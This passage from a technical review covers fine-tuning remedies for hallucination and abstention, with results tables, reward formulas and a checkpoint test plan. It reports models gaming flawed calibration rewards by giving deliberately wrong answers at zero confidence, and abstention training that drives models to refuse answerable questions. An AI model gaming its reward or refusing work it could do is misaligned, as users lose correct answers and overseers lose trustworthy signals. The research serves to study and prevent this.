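| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

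The three larger models gained 69 to 93 points on every set of unanswerable questions, including the factual ones. Their average accuracy on answerable mathematics fell by 2 to 4 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 5 points on GSM8K and Llama lost 4. The largest losses, of up to 10 points, were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

The smallest model showed a similar decline, with almost no benefit on mathematics. When unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data, however, its average refusal rate reached about 90% with little loss of accuracy. The right proportion of unanswerable problems therefore depends on the model.

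The reward itself explains why a high proportion is risky. Suppose a share *u* of the problems is unanswerable, and a model can't tell which ones. If it can solve an answerable problem with probability *p*, an attempt earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average and a refusal earns *u*. Refusing then pays better whenever

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If 10% of the training problems are unanswerable, a model that can't tell them from the others does best to refuse any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time. With 30% the threshold rises to 43%, and with 50% it reaches 100%, so the model does best to refuse everything. The models in the experiment could partly tell the problems apart, but a 50% share still lowered average accuracy from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Faulty examples further encourage refusal. When the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's problems by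 hand, about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

The largest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could answer, because all five tests of answerable questions were mathematical. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score of 99% on SelfAware doesn't rule this out, since a model that refused every factual question would score 100%.

### Rewards that score stated confidence

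A model can also answer every question and state its confidence in each answer, leaving the user to decide which to trust. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines which rewards encourage both correct answers and accurate confidence. Many earlier rewards used the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

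The Brier score alone has a serious flaw. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points on average if it states its confidence honestly. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of zero, it loses nothing. Adding a point for each correct answer fixes this, provided that the penalty is not too large. With a penalty of size *k*, the average reward for an answer with probability *p* of being right, stated honestly, is

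$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

For *k* = 1 this equals *p*², which is always positive and rises with *p*, so the model scores highest by answering as well as it can. For *k* = 2 it is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so on hard questions a deliberately wrong answer scores higher. A logarithmic penalty has the same problem when *p* is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct with each reward. The table shows its accuracy on the easiest third of the categories in DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems, and on the hardest questions from a version of HotpotQA with some source passages removed.

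| Reward | If right | If wrong | Average reward at 30% | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, *k* = 1 | 1 − (1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | 0.09 | 51.1% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier, *k* = 2 | 1 − 2(1 − *c*)² | −2*c*² | −0.12 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithm | 1 + ln *c* | ln(1 − *c*) | −0.31 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
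| Brier only | −(1 − *c*)² | −*c*² | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the flawed rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" and gave a confidence of zero. This avoids a confident error, but a model that does it on mathematics it could solve is of little use. The damage also depended on the questions. On the ordinary version of HotpotQA, where the model was right about two thirds of the time, the *k* = 2 and logarithmic rewards lowered its score by only about a point.

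The sound reward, with *k* = 1, lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points on any test, and the trained model was well calibrated on BigMath, another mathematics collection. The model trained on correctness alone was the most overconfident. But another reward that met all of Tan and colleagues' theoretical conditions left the model with 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, 20 points below training on correctness alone, so meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee good results. The test questions also came from the same collections as the training questions, so these results don't show whether good calibration carries over to other subjects.

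### Corrected reward models

Where no program can check the answer, the confidence bias of the reward model is the thing to correct. Leng and colleagues attached high and low confidence scores to both the better and the worse answer in each pair. They then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{better, high}} - r_{\text{better, low}}\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(r_{\text{worse, low}} - r_{\text{worse, high}}\bigr)$$

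Here *r* is the reward model's score and σ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Their second method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during reinforcement learning. It removes the stated confidence *s* from the answer, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

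If the average score is 1, an answer that scores 2 earns 2.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 with a stated confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 0 earns −0.8 with the high confidence and 0.8 with the low one.

Both methods lowered calibration error, while accuracy stayed similar or improved. Leng and colleagues highlight a result in which the corrected reward model lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error on GSM8K by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points compared with standard training. Both methods also preserved scores for open-ended conversation. The first method needs some extra reward-model training, but neither requires anyone to supply correct answers.

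That convenience is also a weakness, because the methods treat an answer as better if people prefer it or the reward model scores it higher. If that answer is false, both methods teach the model to be confident about it. The corrected reward model also ranked answers much as the original did when the answers carried no confidence score, so it may do little to reduce assertive wording in ordinary replies.

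### Preference training against invented tools

Yin and colleagues first tried instructions in the prompt, which barely reduced invented tool calls. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced them substantially but also made the model much less useful. They conclude that reducing tool hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", a stronger claim than tests of two remedies can support. Nobody has yet tried adapting Shi, Zhao and Song's method to this model by mixing tasks with missing tools into its training and rewarding it for saying that a tool is missing.

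### The trade-off between abstaining and answering

A model can reduce its false answers by refusing more often, so a useful test must also count refusals of answerable questions. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, October 2026) presents such a test, with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. A search program gives the model five passages from the game's wiki as it stood in March 2025. The passages usually help with 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about features added later (for example, how much protection copper horse armour gives), so the model should say that it doesn't know. Claiming that the item doesn't exist counts as a failure.

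They tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. One, Trust-Align, learned from preference pairs to answer only from the documents provided. Another, Abstain-R1, learned by reinforcement learning to refuse and to explain what information was missing. The approximate figures below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | Attempts, answerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
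|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B, based on it | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B, based on it | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B, based on it | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

For Trust-Align 3B, correct abstention rose by 54 points and attempts at answerable questions fell by 54 points. By this measure, the training made the model abstain more often without improving its ability to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. It abstained on 395 of the answerable questions, on which the original model averaged 43%. The larger version did worse, with correct abstention up 33 points and attempts at answerable questions down 53 points.

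Abstain-R1 did better, but mostly because of its prompt. Before training, the original model given the same prompt abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training then raised correct abstention by 12 points and lowered attempts by about 3 points, which is a good trade-off.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for abstention moves models along the trade-off instead of beyond it, based on a frontier drawn through 40 other combinations of model and setting. None of the three models clearly beat that frontier, but many of the models that define it are far larger, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started well below it. A small model that reaches the frontier has improved, even if a developer could get the same balance from an existing larger one. The test also differed from the conditions the models had trained for. Trust-Align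 had learned to ignore its own knowledge, although this test allowed models to use it, and Abstain-R1 had trained without retrieved passages.

Shi, Zhao and Song's results look much better, with far more refusals for a small loss of accuracy. The kind of question may explain the difference. Anyone who works through a mathematics problem with a missing condition can find the gap, and training can reward a model for noticing it. Nothing in a question about copper horse armour shows that the answer is missing, so the model has to judge the limits of its own knowledge. The mathematics models were also never tested on answerable factual questions, where the drawbacks might have appeared.

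Giving a model better information can increase both correct abstention and attempts at answerable questions. Across the 40 combinations, providing the wiki passages raised correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% on average, and attempts from 90.6% to 97.3%. But when models could ask for up to two further rounds of searching, correct abstention fell to 46.4% and accuracy barely rose.

### The remedies compared

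The results in this table come from different models and tests, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Change | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | 93% of held-out known facts kept, against 78% | Few new facts learned |
| Remove unknown facts | 96% kept | No new facts; about 20 test answers per question |
| Answer unknown questions with "I don't know" | Wrong answers down 35 points | Correct answers down 7 points |
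| Train only attention layers | 93% kept | 1% of new facts learned; 3 points of preference on Alpaca |
| Self-distillation | 91% kept | Under 1.5 points of new facts; extra computation |
| Weight penalties, LoRA | 78–84% kept | Stronger penalties hinder learning |
| Known facts last | Close to training on known facts only | Some known facts needed; retention of new ones unclear |
| 10% unanswerable problems | Refusals up 69–93 points in three of four models | 2–4 points of mathematics accuracy; effect on answerable facts unknown |
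| Correctness and Brier reward, *k* = 1 | Good calibration on mathematics | Up to about 2 points of accuracy |
| Corrected reward model | Calibration error down 6.4 points on GSM8K | Extra training; may not affect wording |
| DPO against invented tools | Fewer invented calls | Substantial loss of usefulness |
| Fine-tuning to abstain (Trust-Align 3B) | Correct abstention up 54 points | Attempts at answerable questions down 54 points |

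Self-distillation has the best record against factual forgetting when the new facts matter. When they don't, it is simpler to remove them from the training data or train only the attention layers. No remedy for refusals has an equally clear record, because the most impressive results come from the narrowest tests.

### A test plan for fine-tuning

Anyone fine-tuning a model can watch for these problems by running a fixed set of tests, on tasks the model isn't being trained for, at every saved checkpoint. The tests should start before training and run several times during the first pass through the data, because some of the damage appears that early. The limits below are rough starting points based on the effects in these studies.

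| Measure | How to test it | Stop the run if |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | About 1,000 questions on unrelated subjects that the original model answers reliably; count wrong answers and refusals separately | Accuracy falls more than 2 points below its best value at two checkpoints in a row |
| Abstention | Answerable and unanswerable questions in the same style and on the same subjects | Abstention on unanswerable questions falls steadily, or refusals of answerable ones rise as fast as correct abstentions |
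| Confidence | Accuracy minus average confidence, and the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence | Overconfidence grows by more than 3 points, or confident answers become less reliable |
| Missing tools, for agents | Requests that need a tool the model doesn't have | Invented calls or results rise at two checkpoints in a row |
| Target task | A second scorer that plays no part in training | The second score falls while the training score rises |

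Small changes in a model's score may be noise. For known facts, a simple check is to count the questions the model newly gets wrong and those it newly gets right. If 45 of 1,000 went wrong and 15 went right, the net loss is 30. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(45 + 15), or 8, so this loss is probably real. The best earlier checkpoint is a more sensitive baseline than the original model, because learning the answer format can raise the score at first and hide later forgetting.

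Tan and colleagues define calibration bias as accuracy minus average confidence, so it shows the direction of the error as well as its size. A model that is right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 85% has a bias of −15 points, which means it is overconfident.

When a measure crosses its limit, the developer can return to the last good checkpoint and choose a remedy based on which measure failed. If accuracy on known facts fell, self-distillation or different data may help. If abstention fell, the developer should add unanswerable examples, together with answerable ones from the same subjects. If only the second scorer's results are poor, the reward needs repair before training continues. The developer should also keep a separate set of questions for a single final test, because choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the monitored questions makes that score overstate its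 performance.
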